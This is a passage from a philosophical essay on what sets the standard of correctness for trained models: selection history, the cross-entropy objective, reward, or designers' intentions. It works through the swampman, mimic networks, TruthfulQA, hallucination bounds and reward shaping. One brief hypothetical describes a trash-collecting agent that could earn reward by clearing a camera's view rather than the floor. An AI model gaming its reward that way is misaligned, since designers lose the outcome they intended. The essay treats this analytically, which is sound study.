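Functions set standards only in a thin sense. A tapeworm's hooks have the function of gripping its host's gut, so hooks that slip are defective, even though only the tapeworm has any reason to want them to grip. Butlin uses "norm" in this sense, for any non-arbitrary standard of correct or better performance. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) likewise speak of "descriptive normativity" in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a paper about whether a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world.

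If the chess program's blunder is correct by the standard of its training, then the program has not malfunctioned. A designer can accept this and still be unhappy with the blunder and replace the program.

### The same weights by accident

A history-based theory has an odd consequence for things without a history. Imagine that a random-number generator fills an empty network with numbers that happen to equal the matching model's weights. Even for a toy network of 1,000 weights, with 16 bits each, the odds against this are about 2 to the power 16,000 to 1, a number with more than 4,800 digits, so this is purely a thought experiment. It is a software version of the philosophers' "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp.

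An ordinary copy of the model's file has its weights because the original's weights did well in training, just as offspring have stripes because their ancestors' stripes worked. But no effect of the accidental duplicate's weights explains why they are there. According to the argument from training, those weights therefore have no function, and the duplicate cannot be right or wrong about average players. Yet it has every capacity the original has, because it would give the same outputs to the same inputs under the same conditions.

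Butlin accepts the equivalent result for the swampman, who in his view would not immediately be an agent. A related defence concerns mental representation. As Richmond explains in *What really lives in the swamp*, teleosemantics treats representation as a scientific kind whose members have a certain sort of selection history. If that is right, a perfect lookalike need not belong to the kind, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical composition would not be water. The theory should be judged by whether the kind helps to explain real cases, and our hunches about imaginary replicas are weak evidence about that.

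This defence is reasonable, and the verdict on the duplicate is not ad hoc. Citing a function was meant to explain why the model is as it is, and any such explanation would be false for the duplicate. But suppose the original sometimes gives illegal moves a high probability. The duplicate would too, and a chess coach who used it would report a bug. I doubt any coach would withdraw the report after learning where the weights came from.

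 The coach's complaint rests on what the model is being used for, and its training has nothing to do with it.

Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Functions* contrasts the selected-effects theory with the *goal-contribution account*, which defines a trait's function as its regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. This definition does not depend on history, so the swampman's heart would have the function of pumping from its first beat. A chess model has no biological goals, so the natural way to apply the account to it would be to look to the goals of its users. The standard for both the original model and its duplicate would then come from those goals instead of from training.

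### The same behaviour by a different route

Butlin discusses a less fanciful case in which two systems behave alike but have different histories. If developers know what a reinforcement learner does in every situation, they can use its choices as labels and train a second network on them by supervised learning. The second network mimics the original, so in the game with the key, it takes the key whenever the original would. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent with a goal.

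One objection is that the mimic also takes the key because of the chest, since the chest explains why the original took the key and therefore why the labels are what they are. Butlin accepts that the chest influenced the training data in this way, but replies that the mimic's own learning process was insensitive to the chest, since it would have copied a pointless action just as faithfully.

The two histories also imply different errors. Suppose the original habitually grabs the trinket instead of the key in one room, and the mimic has learned to do the same. The original has made a mistake, because the key would have led to more reward, but the mimic has not, because its action matches its label. If the mimic had taken the key in that room, it would have played better but failed by the standard of its training. This has some practical relevance because developers often train one model on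 the outputs of another.

Systems that behave alike may also differ inside. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of image-recognition networks from identical weights, trained them on the same tasks in opposite orders, and then gave both the same further training. In a version with rotated handwritten digits, all five pairs ended up behaving alike but still had measurable internal differences that reflected the original task order. This is some evidence against assuming that a perfect mimic is the same system as the original, but it is not evidence that the mimic lacks a goal, because Mutlu varied the order of the tasks and not the type of learning.

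Someone who uses the word "goal" only to predict behaviour has little reason not to apply it to the mimic. But the difference in training history could start to affect behaviour if learning continued. If someone emptied the chest, the original's estimated value for taking the key would fall with experience, while the mimic would keep taking the key until someone supplied new labels.

### What did training select for?

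Even if training produces functions, we still have to say what they are. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, flying things. Most of these have been flies, which are food. When the frog swallows a speck of dirt, has it made a mistake?

Williams, following Shea, says that a frog that snaps at dirt has made a mistake. The habit persisted because the things frogs caught were nutritious, and being small and dark does not explain this. But in the frog's past, the small dark things and the food were largely the same objects. A frog that ignored small dark things would have starved, so their appearance also helps explain why the habit persisted. One could also describe the habit as being for catching flies in particular, or simply for having more offspring. Each description fits the history, but they differ on whether it is correct to snap at dirt or at a nutritious insect that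 isn't a fly.

A classifier that learned to recognise cows raises the same problem. Annotators looked at photographs and labelled them "cow" or "no cow", and training reduced the loss computed from those labels. The classifier might be for detecting cows or for matching the annotators. Imagine three new photographs:

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | If it is for detecting cows | If it is for matching annotators |
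|---|---|---|---|
| A cow that annotators would take for a horse | "Cow" | Correct | Mistake |
| A plastic cow that annotators would take for a real one | "Cow" | Mistake | Correct |
| A cow on a beach, which annotators would recognise | "No cow" | Mistake | Mistake |

The training procedure compared the model's answers with labels and never had access to a cow. If the annotators had consistently labelled plastic cows as real ones, the weights would have been fitted to those labels. This favours matching the annotators as the standard. But the annotators wrote "cow" because they saw cows, so cows also help to explain the weights, though indirectly. On the selected-effects theory, a feature's function comes from the causes of its persistence, but the theory doesn't specify how far back to trace them. The choice matters because stopping at the labels gives a standard very like the training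 objective, while going back to the cows gives one very like the intended competence.

Saying that the classifier's features are for lowering the loss doesn't explain why this network responds to horns and udders. It is in a sense the safest answer, because that effect drove every update, but it applies equally to every useful part of every trained network. It is like saying that the frog's habit is for having offspring. Butlin's wording suggests a better account, in which a feature becomes stable because its effects help to bring about the right feedback, and its function is to produce those effects. On this reading, the classifier's features are preserved because they lower the loss, but their function is to recognise something.

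The beach photograph is easier in one respect. If the classifier says "no cow" because it learned to rely on grass, a defender of the training standard can still call the answer a mistake. Relying on grass lowered the loss only because grass tended to accompany the label, just as small dark things fed frogs only because they tended to be food. The defender therefore need not approve of every shortcut that training produced. But if every cow in the training photographs stood on grass, the history fits "cows on grass" as well as "cows". A game whose coin always lies at the far right has the same problem, since it rewards running right as much as reaching the coin.

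### Which stage of training counts?

Language models make the problem harder because developers train them in stages with different kinds of feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate function*, predicting the next word, from *ultimate functions* that it may fulfil by doing so, such as stating facts correctly. They argue that human feedback in post-training can give a model ultimate functions. Raters rank answers by criteria that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to score well with that network. The reward therefore depends partly on the facts, so a false statement is a failure even if it is a likely continuation of the text.

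Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, and it also answers "Warsaw". This answer is still a success if the model has only learned to predict text, because "Warsaw" remains the most likely continuation, but it is an error if human feedback has given the model the task of answering truthfully.

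The choice of standard can change how an experiment is interpreted. Williams discusses a study in which Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, as the models processed city names. Pushing the activity away from a pattern that encoded a city's true coordinates made the models markedly worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it closer helped slightly. Chen and colleagues judged performance by counting true answers. Williams objects that both models had only learned to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers were rather than by whether the answers were true.

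Williams says that human feedback selects against bad answers because they are bad, but it may not select for truth. The raters stand between the facts and the reward, just as the annotators stood between the cows and the labels. In the Polish example, raters who had not heard the news would prefer "Warsaw". Their approval, or strictly speaking the second network's prediction of it, directly shaped the model. Truth is a more distant cause, and only to the extent that raters know the facts and care about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a function doesn't require perfect feedback, and that raters instructed to reward truthfulness connect the model to the facts more directly than a large body of text does. That seems right, but it relies on a preference for the more distant cause, and someone who accepts that preference here should also accept that the classifier is for detecting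 cows.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training matters because use alone does not change a thing's function, but use together with further optimisation does. Play-Doh, for example, began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have barely changed the basic formula, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. In their view, a language model retrained to answer questions is like Play-Doh.

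Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that post-training gives a model functions that involve the world. He agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that text prediction alone does not plausibly do so, since a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. But he thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure gave models these functions, when the earlier stage of training is what made them impressive. GPT-3, for instance, improved on earlier fine-tuned systems in a range of language tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. Grindrod argues that the models' outputs still have meaning, which comes from the public language to which the words belong.

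I don't think oddness is enough to refute the view, since a small change late in a feature's history can give it a new function.

Feathers that first kept animals warm could later acquire a function in flight, no matter how much of their structure was already in place. Grindrod's description of post-training as marginal is also dated. Coelho Mollo and Millière, returning to their argument in 2026, note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what these models can do.

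Grindrod's point about proportion still leaves a difficulty, because text prediction shaped most of what is in a chatbot's weights and later training preserved much of it. The chatbot therefore has two training histories, which conflict whenever the likely answer is not the one raters would reward. Selected-effects theorists often give priority to recent selection, as Dong and Piccinini mention, and this would favour post-training. But that priority needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the idea that functions come from history.

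Coelho Mollo and Millière make two further suggestions about models without post-training. The first is that a prompt containing a few worked examples may set such a model a task with its own standard of correctness. This fits poorly with the argument from training, because a prompt doesn't change the weights and so stabilises nothing in them. The second, more promising suggestion is that a model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop internal states that track the position of the pieces, because tracking them helps it predict. Those states would then have the function of tracking the board. If the matching model in the chess example had such states and they misplaced a bishop, that would be an error by the standard of its training, even if the model still predicted the player's move correctly.

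### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learners usually do not want reward, though Butlin's claim that maximising reward is what makes their outputs correct may suggest that they do. His example is a system that gets a reward for picking up trash. Turner thinks the reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as those for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away, rather than serving as a measure of how good it is to have the trash put away.

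He concludes that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else, and that reward is not best understood as a measure of how good an outcome is.

The first conclusion is compatible with Butlin's account. Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, and his "goals" depend on how a system's behaviour came about. A system's history can make higher reward the measure of its success even if the system doesn't represent reward, just as evolution can preserve a frog's habits because they contribute to reproduction even if the frog has no idea of reproduction.

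Whether a system represents and pursues its reward depends partly on the algorithm. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the rewards it expects in each situation and another of where each action leads. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead, adds up the expected rewards for every possible sequence of actions, and starts the sequence with the highest total, so it literally calculates and maximises reward. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's thesis can fail even for the simpler methods he had in mind, because of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that contains its own learning algorithm. Turner's argument is therefore better taken as a warning against assuming that trained systems seek reward than as proof that they never do.

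His other conclusion bears more directly on the standard of success. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in the study of natural agents, where theorists want reward to be both a simple signal that updates behaviour and the valuable thing an agent tries to achieve. If reward only updates behaviour, it resembles the classifier's loss. It explains why the trash-seeking routine persisted, but the routine's function is the effect that earned the reward, which seems to be putting trash away and is close to what the designers wanted. But if the reward came from a camera that checked whether the floor looked clear, clearing the camera's view also earned the reward every time, and neither Turner's argument nor the selected-effects theory determines which effect is the routine's function.

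## What counts as correct under the training objective of a language model

It is easier to work out what the first stage of a language model's training selects for than what the reward for picking up trash did, because the objective is a short formula and we can prove which model would satisfy it best. That model would still repeat common falsehoods, so the gap between the training objective and the intended competence doesn't come only from failed training.

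### The best possible predictor

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Large Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of each token as conditional on all the tokens before it. As in the chess example, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01, the model's probability for the whole text. The three losses, 0.693, 1.609 and 2.303, add up to 4.605, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.01. A model that predicts tokens therefore also assigns a probability to every possible text, and its total loss on a text depends only on that probability.

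Let p(x) be the probability that text x turns up in the source of the training data, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss is called the *cross-entropy*:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

For every text that can occur, −ln q(x) is equal to −ln p(x) + ln [p(x)/q(x)]. Substituting this into the sum gives

L(q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The sum that contains only p is the *entropy* of the data, which measures how unpredictable the texts are and does not depend on the model. The sum that contains q is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data.

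The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only when t is 1. If we set t to q(x)/p(x), multiply by p(x) and sum over the texts that can occur, we find that Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ q(x) − Σ p(x). This difference is at most zero, because over these texts p sums to 1 and q sums to at most 1. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero. It is zero only if the model gives every text exactly its probability in the data, so only that model has the lowest possible loss.

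In the chess position, the entropy is 0.90 nats. The matching model's divergence is zero, and the sound-move model's is 3.23 − 0.90 = 2.33 nats. The proof holds whether the data contain good moves or blunders, because p depends only on how often people write something, not on whether they are right.

### One formula, three standards

"The training objective" can mean the formula, its average value over the training sample, or its average value over the whole distribution the sample came from. The same output can be correct under one of these meanings and incorrect under another.

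The formula, minus the logarithm of q(x), scores a prediction against a supplied text, so it doesn't make any output correct until someone specifies which texts count. For example, it favours average players' blunders when applied to their chess games, and strong moves when applied to a chess engine's games.

The model with the lowest loss on a sample may not have the lowest expected loss on the distribution the sample came from. If a fair coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, a model that gives heads a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 on those tosses, and a model that gives heads 50% has 0.69. Over all future tosses, the 70% model has an expected loss of 0.78, and the 50% model still has 0.69. The effect is more extreme with long texts, because few occur more than once. A model that gives each of a million different training texts a probability of one in a million, and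 every other text zero, has the lowest possible loss on the sample. If correctness is judged by the sample alone, it is therefore a mistake to give any new text a probability above zero.

Hardly anyone wants to judge a model only by the texts in its training sample, but this standard is awkward to reject for someone who takes the standard of correctness from training, because only those texts produced losses and only those losses changed the weights. A defender of the training-based standard can reply that if training shows the model each text only once, every update tests the model on a text it has not yet seen, so the losses estimate the average loss over the whole distribution. That is a good reply, but someone still has to specify the distribution. The same collection of web pages could be a sample of the web in one year or of written English in general, and the natural way to decide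 is to ask what the developers were trying to collect.

Some theorists define errors by the training distribution. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, which *Innovation* (2026) adopts, a fact is any statement that has some chance of appearing in the documents, and there is no other notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true. False sentences in Wikipedia count as facts.

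### A correct grammar with a worse score

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied a case in which everyone agrees on the intended competence. Each string in their artificial language has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" or "aaabbb". A random procedure generates each string, adding another pair with probability 0.7 and otherwise stopping. A network reads the symbols one at a time and predicts the next. After the first b, the rest of the string is certain, including where it ends, and Lan and colleagues measured accuracy on that part.

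The weights of one small network were set by hand to predict strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. It counts up for each a and down for each b, and gives the right probabilities for strings of any length. Networks of the same design were then trained under 3,360 combinations of settings, and the one with the lowest loss on a separate validation set was selected. Its training set had 950 strings of up to 21 pairs, and the validation strings had 22 to 71 pairs. The selected network handled every string of up to 72 pairs, but at 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early.

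The table compares the two networks with a third, trained without a weight penalty or early stopping (halting training when the validation loss stops improving). Accuracy is measured on strings of 1 to 1,500 pairs. The losses are the lowest that Lan and colleagues found when they made small changes to each network's weights.

| | Hand-built network | Best trained network | Trained without early stopping |
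|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 77.3% | 65.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy plus L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy plus L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Minimum description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The least accurate network has the lowest cross-entropy because it has fitted chance patterns in the sample, much like the model that gives heads 70%. Over the whole distribution, the correct probabilities have the lowest cross-entropy, as the derivation shows, but here the margin is tiny. The chance of a string with 73 or more pairs is 0.7 to the power 73, about 5 in a trillion. A network that miscounts only such strings scores almost as well on the training objective as one that counts correctly, although it hasn't learned the rule its designers wanted.

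Developers add L1 and L2 penalties, which grow with the size of the weights, to discourage overfitting. These penalties heavily favour the trained networks, but the hand-built network was bound to do badly on them because it uses weights of 127 and 254 to keep its counter steady. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a correct network with a better score could exist. Minimum description length instead counts the bits needed to describe the network plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. A whole number such as 127 takes fewer bits to describe than a complicated fraction, and the hand-built network scores better than the trained ones.

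Lan and colleagues conclude that networks miss such solutions because of the objectives, not because of unlucky training runs. They examined only one language and the neighbourhood of a few networks, so their evidence can't establish this for neural networks in general. Standard training methods also can't optimize their preferred objective, because it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

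### Falsehoods that people repeat

More data would gradually correct the score in the artificial language, but they do not help when the texts themselves are wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a language model gives a false answer. The first is that the model has not learned the patterns of its training data well enough. GPT-3, a model released in 2020, answered "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. The second is that the false answer has a high likelihood in the training distribution, which makes it an *imitative falsehood*. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis.

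Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer the knuckle question give the myth and 30% give the truth. A model that matches these shares has an expected loss of 0.61, and one that assigns the truth a probability of 95% has an expected loss of 2.11. Further training on the same kind of text would push the truthful model towards the myth. The wrong product is therefore an error under the objective, but the myth is not. A designer who wanted a reliable source of information would consider both to be errors, and the myth is harder to remove.

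Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model and prompt produced truthful answers to 58% of the questions, while a human participant who could search the internet reached 94% on a sample of 250. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

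Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This would be expected if better predictors learn popular errors better, but some other feature of the questions might also have caused large models to fail. Lin and colleagues therefore changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia in the same form. Larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Both results support the explanation that the models were imitating popular errors, though Lin and colleagues could not rule out weaknesses connected with the questions' meaning.

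The trend has since reversed. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to improve with size even for *base models*, which have had no post-training. This is consistent with the derivation. A model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, and a myth that is likely in a casual conversation is unlikely in a medical reference book. A predictor that is better at recognising a careful source should expect more truth from it. How often the ideal predictor repeats a myth therefore depends on the prompt, and a model that learns from human text need not be as wrong as the average human text.

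Many evaluators use the benchmark's multiple-choice versions because they are easy to score, but the correct answer can often be guessed from the answer options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's team responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that six surface features, such as an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation, still separate many of the true answers from the false ones. Their project page reports 68.9% accuracy for this method, where guessing would give 50%. They released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the accuracy falls to 52.2%. *HalluLens* (2025) adds that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out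 of date.

These flaws make recent multiple-choice scores hard to interpret, but they don't explain the 2021 result, because people judged the full sentences that the models wrote.

### Errors from error-free text

A model can also produce falsehoods when every text it learned from is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

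Their explanation compares writing a valid text with recognising one. Take a set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts V and errors E, and suppose that the training data contain only valid ones. A language model can serve as a judge of validity by accepting any text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this judge on an even mix of texts from the training distribution and errors picked at random, and let m be the share it misjudges. Then

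error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Because the mix is even, 2m is the share of real texts that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of real texts rejected exceeds the model's probability for all rejected texts by at most δ. Some of that probability belongs to rejected errors, and the rest belongs to rejected valid texts, which have at most 1/|E| each and so at most |V|/|E| together. The probabilities of the accepted and rejected errors add up to the model's error rate, so 2m is at most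 the error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ, which is the bound.

So a model must generate errors if it can't tell valid texts from invalid ones, there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ is small. Training on cross-entropy tends to make δ small, because otherwise scaling the probabilities of the accepted texts up or down together would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues support this with published results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Calibrated means that, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right.

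Birthdays are a natural application, since they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove, with a probability of at least 99%, a bound based on the *singleton rate*. This is the number of questions that training answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

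The singleton rate works because the number of facts seen only once indicates how many remain unseen. Suppose the rate is 20% in 100 million examples and δ is zero. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model will give false answers to at least 18% of birthday questions. With only 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N is about 0.90 and the bound is useless. The theorem also assumes that the right answers are random and independent, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that future questions are of the same kind and frequency as those in training.

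A language model may guess instead of saying it doesn't know because guessing can give a lower loss. Suppose the training texts always answer questions about people's birthdays with a date, and the model has no information about a particular person's birthday. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so that any date it gives is a guess, its loss is ln 365, or 5.90. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, its loss is 10.51.

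Unlike the knuckle myth, which can be correct by the standard of the whole distribution, an invented birthday is incorrect by that standard. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model identical to the training distribution would make no errors here, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. A model invents a date when it does as well as possible with too little information. They also reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and output "I don't know" for the rest. It would avoid errors by being badly calibrated, which the cross-entropy objective discourages.

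Kalai and colleagues think that invented answers persist after post-training partly because of how people grade models. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 graded this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should then abstain, since answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while a model that is 95% sure should answer, with an expected score of 0.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that common benchmarks help hallucination persist is inferred from incentives, and it depends on how closely developers tune models to those benchmarks.

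### Mistakes that the training task predicts

A language model's training objective can help predict its mistakes, even on tasks that look nothing like prediction. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recommends a "teleological approach", which starts from the problem that a system developed to solve. For example, birds that store thousands of seeds have better spatial memory than related birds that depend less on stored seeds. Similarly, predicting internet text should leave traces in a language model.

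McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better when the task is common in internet text, when the right answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. They varied how likely the answers were by taking sentences from a news site, replacing some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffling the words.

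| Task for GPT-4 | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, by how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 decoded an encoded version of "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users." The probability of an answer given the input is proportional to the probability of the input given the answer, multiplied by the answer's general probability. Suppose a model is slightly unsure of the cipher and assigns the input a probability of 0.9 given the right sentence and 0.1 given a particular wrong sentence, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The products are in the ratio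 0.9 to 10, so the model assigns the right sentence a probability of only about 8%.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do them. A better prompt might raise scores on both the easier and the harder cases without removing the difference.

These mistakes differ from imitative falsehoods, which are correct predictions that happen to be unwelcome. Each message has only one right decoding, so if the people who post decoded messages usually get them right, the ideal predictor would too, however odd the sentence. McCoy and colleagues likewise write that the general probability of the answer should in principle be irrelevant here. GPT-4's "Annabeth" is therefore an error by the training objective as well as for anyone who wants the message decoded, even though the objective explains why the model makes this kind of mistake.

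### Only next-token predictors?

Some people conclude from the training objective that a language model only ever predicts the next token, or that its only purpose is to produce text that sounds right. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's definition, which says that a bullshitter tries to deceive people about what he is doing, but need not deceive them about the facts or about what he believes the facts to be.

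Hicks and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model could be a bullshitter, because a program might not be trying to deceive anyone. According to LLRX's summary, they argue that the models clearly qualify in at least one sense, because these programs cannot be concerned with truth and are "designed to produce text that looks truth-apt", meaning text that looks like it can be true or false. If producing such text is a program's only purpose, it is not malfunctioning when it produces a fluent falsehood.

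Hicks and colleagues are right that the cross-entropy formula contains no term for truth, but truth can still affect what the model learns. Much of what people write is true, and a predictor does better if it can tell which answers knowledgeable people will give. GPT-4's good calibration before reinforcement learning is hard to explain if its probabilities were unrelated to which answers were right. Hicks and colleagues' claim about design is also weaker for a chatbot than for a base model, because developers often use post-training to reduce false answers. They could reply that a model can be sensitive to truth without being concerned with it. That seems correct, but a model can still be wrong without that concern, just as a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature.

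Grzankowski and colleagues object to the word "just" in the claim that models just predict the next token. They argue that someone determined to describe a language model in the most basic terms should not stop at tokens, since the computer is only crunching numbers. The usual reason for stopping at tokens is that training rewarded and punished the model for its tokens, so "next-token predictor" captures something that "number cruncher" leaves out. They argue that reducing everything the model does to token prediction also goes too far. This argument alone doesn't establish which further descriptions are correct, but it requires anyone who stops at tokens to explain why that level is special.

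Later technical work suggests that predicting one token at a time need not be short-sighted. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if a test can tell a model's passages of several tokens from real ones, the model's next-token loss can still be reduced. A model that predicts single tokens well must therefore produce coherent passages. Kalai and colleagues also give little weight to the description of language models as autocomplete, since human speakers produce one word at a time too. Their bound applies to any model that fits a distribution of texts, whether or not it works token by token.

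None of this shows that a base model's outputs should be judged by whether they are true, since text that no test can distinguish from human writing may be as false as human writing. But "it predicts tokens" and "it answers questions" can both accurately describe a model, just as the chess model both predicts players and finds positions that are hard for them. The dispute is then about which description sets the standard for correct performance.

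The prediction standard is hard to apply once people use the model. When a chatbot answers a new question, there is no existing next word for it to predict. We could compare its answer with the text that would probably have followed the question on the web, but nobody will do this, since no one wrote that text and the user asked for an answer.

### When rewards replace prediction

The proof that the ideal model matches the data applies only when the objective is cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward instead. If the true answer in the knuckle example earns 1 and the myth earns 0, the expected reward equals the probability of the true answer. The best model therefore gives the true answer 100%, and the 70/30 split that was ideal for prediction is now incorrect.

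Developers commonly soften this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the base model, the best probability of each answer is proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). The true answer should then get a probability of 76% if β is 0.5 and 96% if β is 0.25. The probability that counts as correct therefore depends partly on how often people repeat the myth and partly on a setting that developers choose for practical reasons.

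Post-training can improve a model by one standard and worsen it by another. The TruthfulQA team reports that base models score substantially below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training makes models more truthful. But in the published results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. That may not matter to a designer who wants a single correct answer, but it does to one who relies on the model's probabilities. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong also favours guessing, for the same reason that binary benchmarks do.

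Replacing the objective doesn't fully remove the tendencies that a model learned from prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. It did much better than the earlier models on rare versions of common tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

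Near-perfect scores can hide such effects, so McCoy and colleagues also made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though it was almost equally accurate on both tasks. These results are from 2024 and may not hold for later reasoning models.

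McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimisation a system has undergone. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, but McCoy and colleagues think it probably included a large amount of next-word prediction. In the cipher task, a wrong decoding is incorrect whichever stage of training sets the standard, because it is both a bad prediction and a failure to solve the problem. The choice of stage does matter for the knuckle myth, because text prediction can favour the myth and a reward for truth would not.

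## The designers' purpose as the source of the standard

A clock that steadily loses ten minutes a day is a bad clock because people make clocks to tell the time. Nothing in the physics of its springs and gears makes its pace wrong. The same goes for other artefacts, the things that people make for a purpose. If a trained model is an artefact too, then it performs correctly when it does what its designers made it to do, and the loss or reward was only a tool they used to make it. In the invented chess example, the designer who wanted strong play can then call the blunder a failure, however accurate the model's probabilities were.

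### A machine that fell from the sky

Saul Kripke, who devised the "quus" puzzle, also argued that what counts as a fault in a machine depends on what its designers intended. He published the argument only as a long footnote in 1982 and developed it in lectures in 1984. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, which likens mental states to the states of a program running on a computer, but much of the argument concerns ordinary machines.

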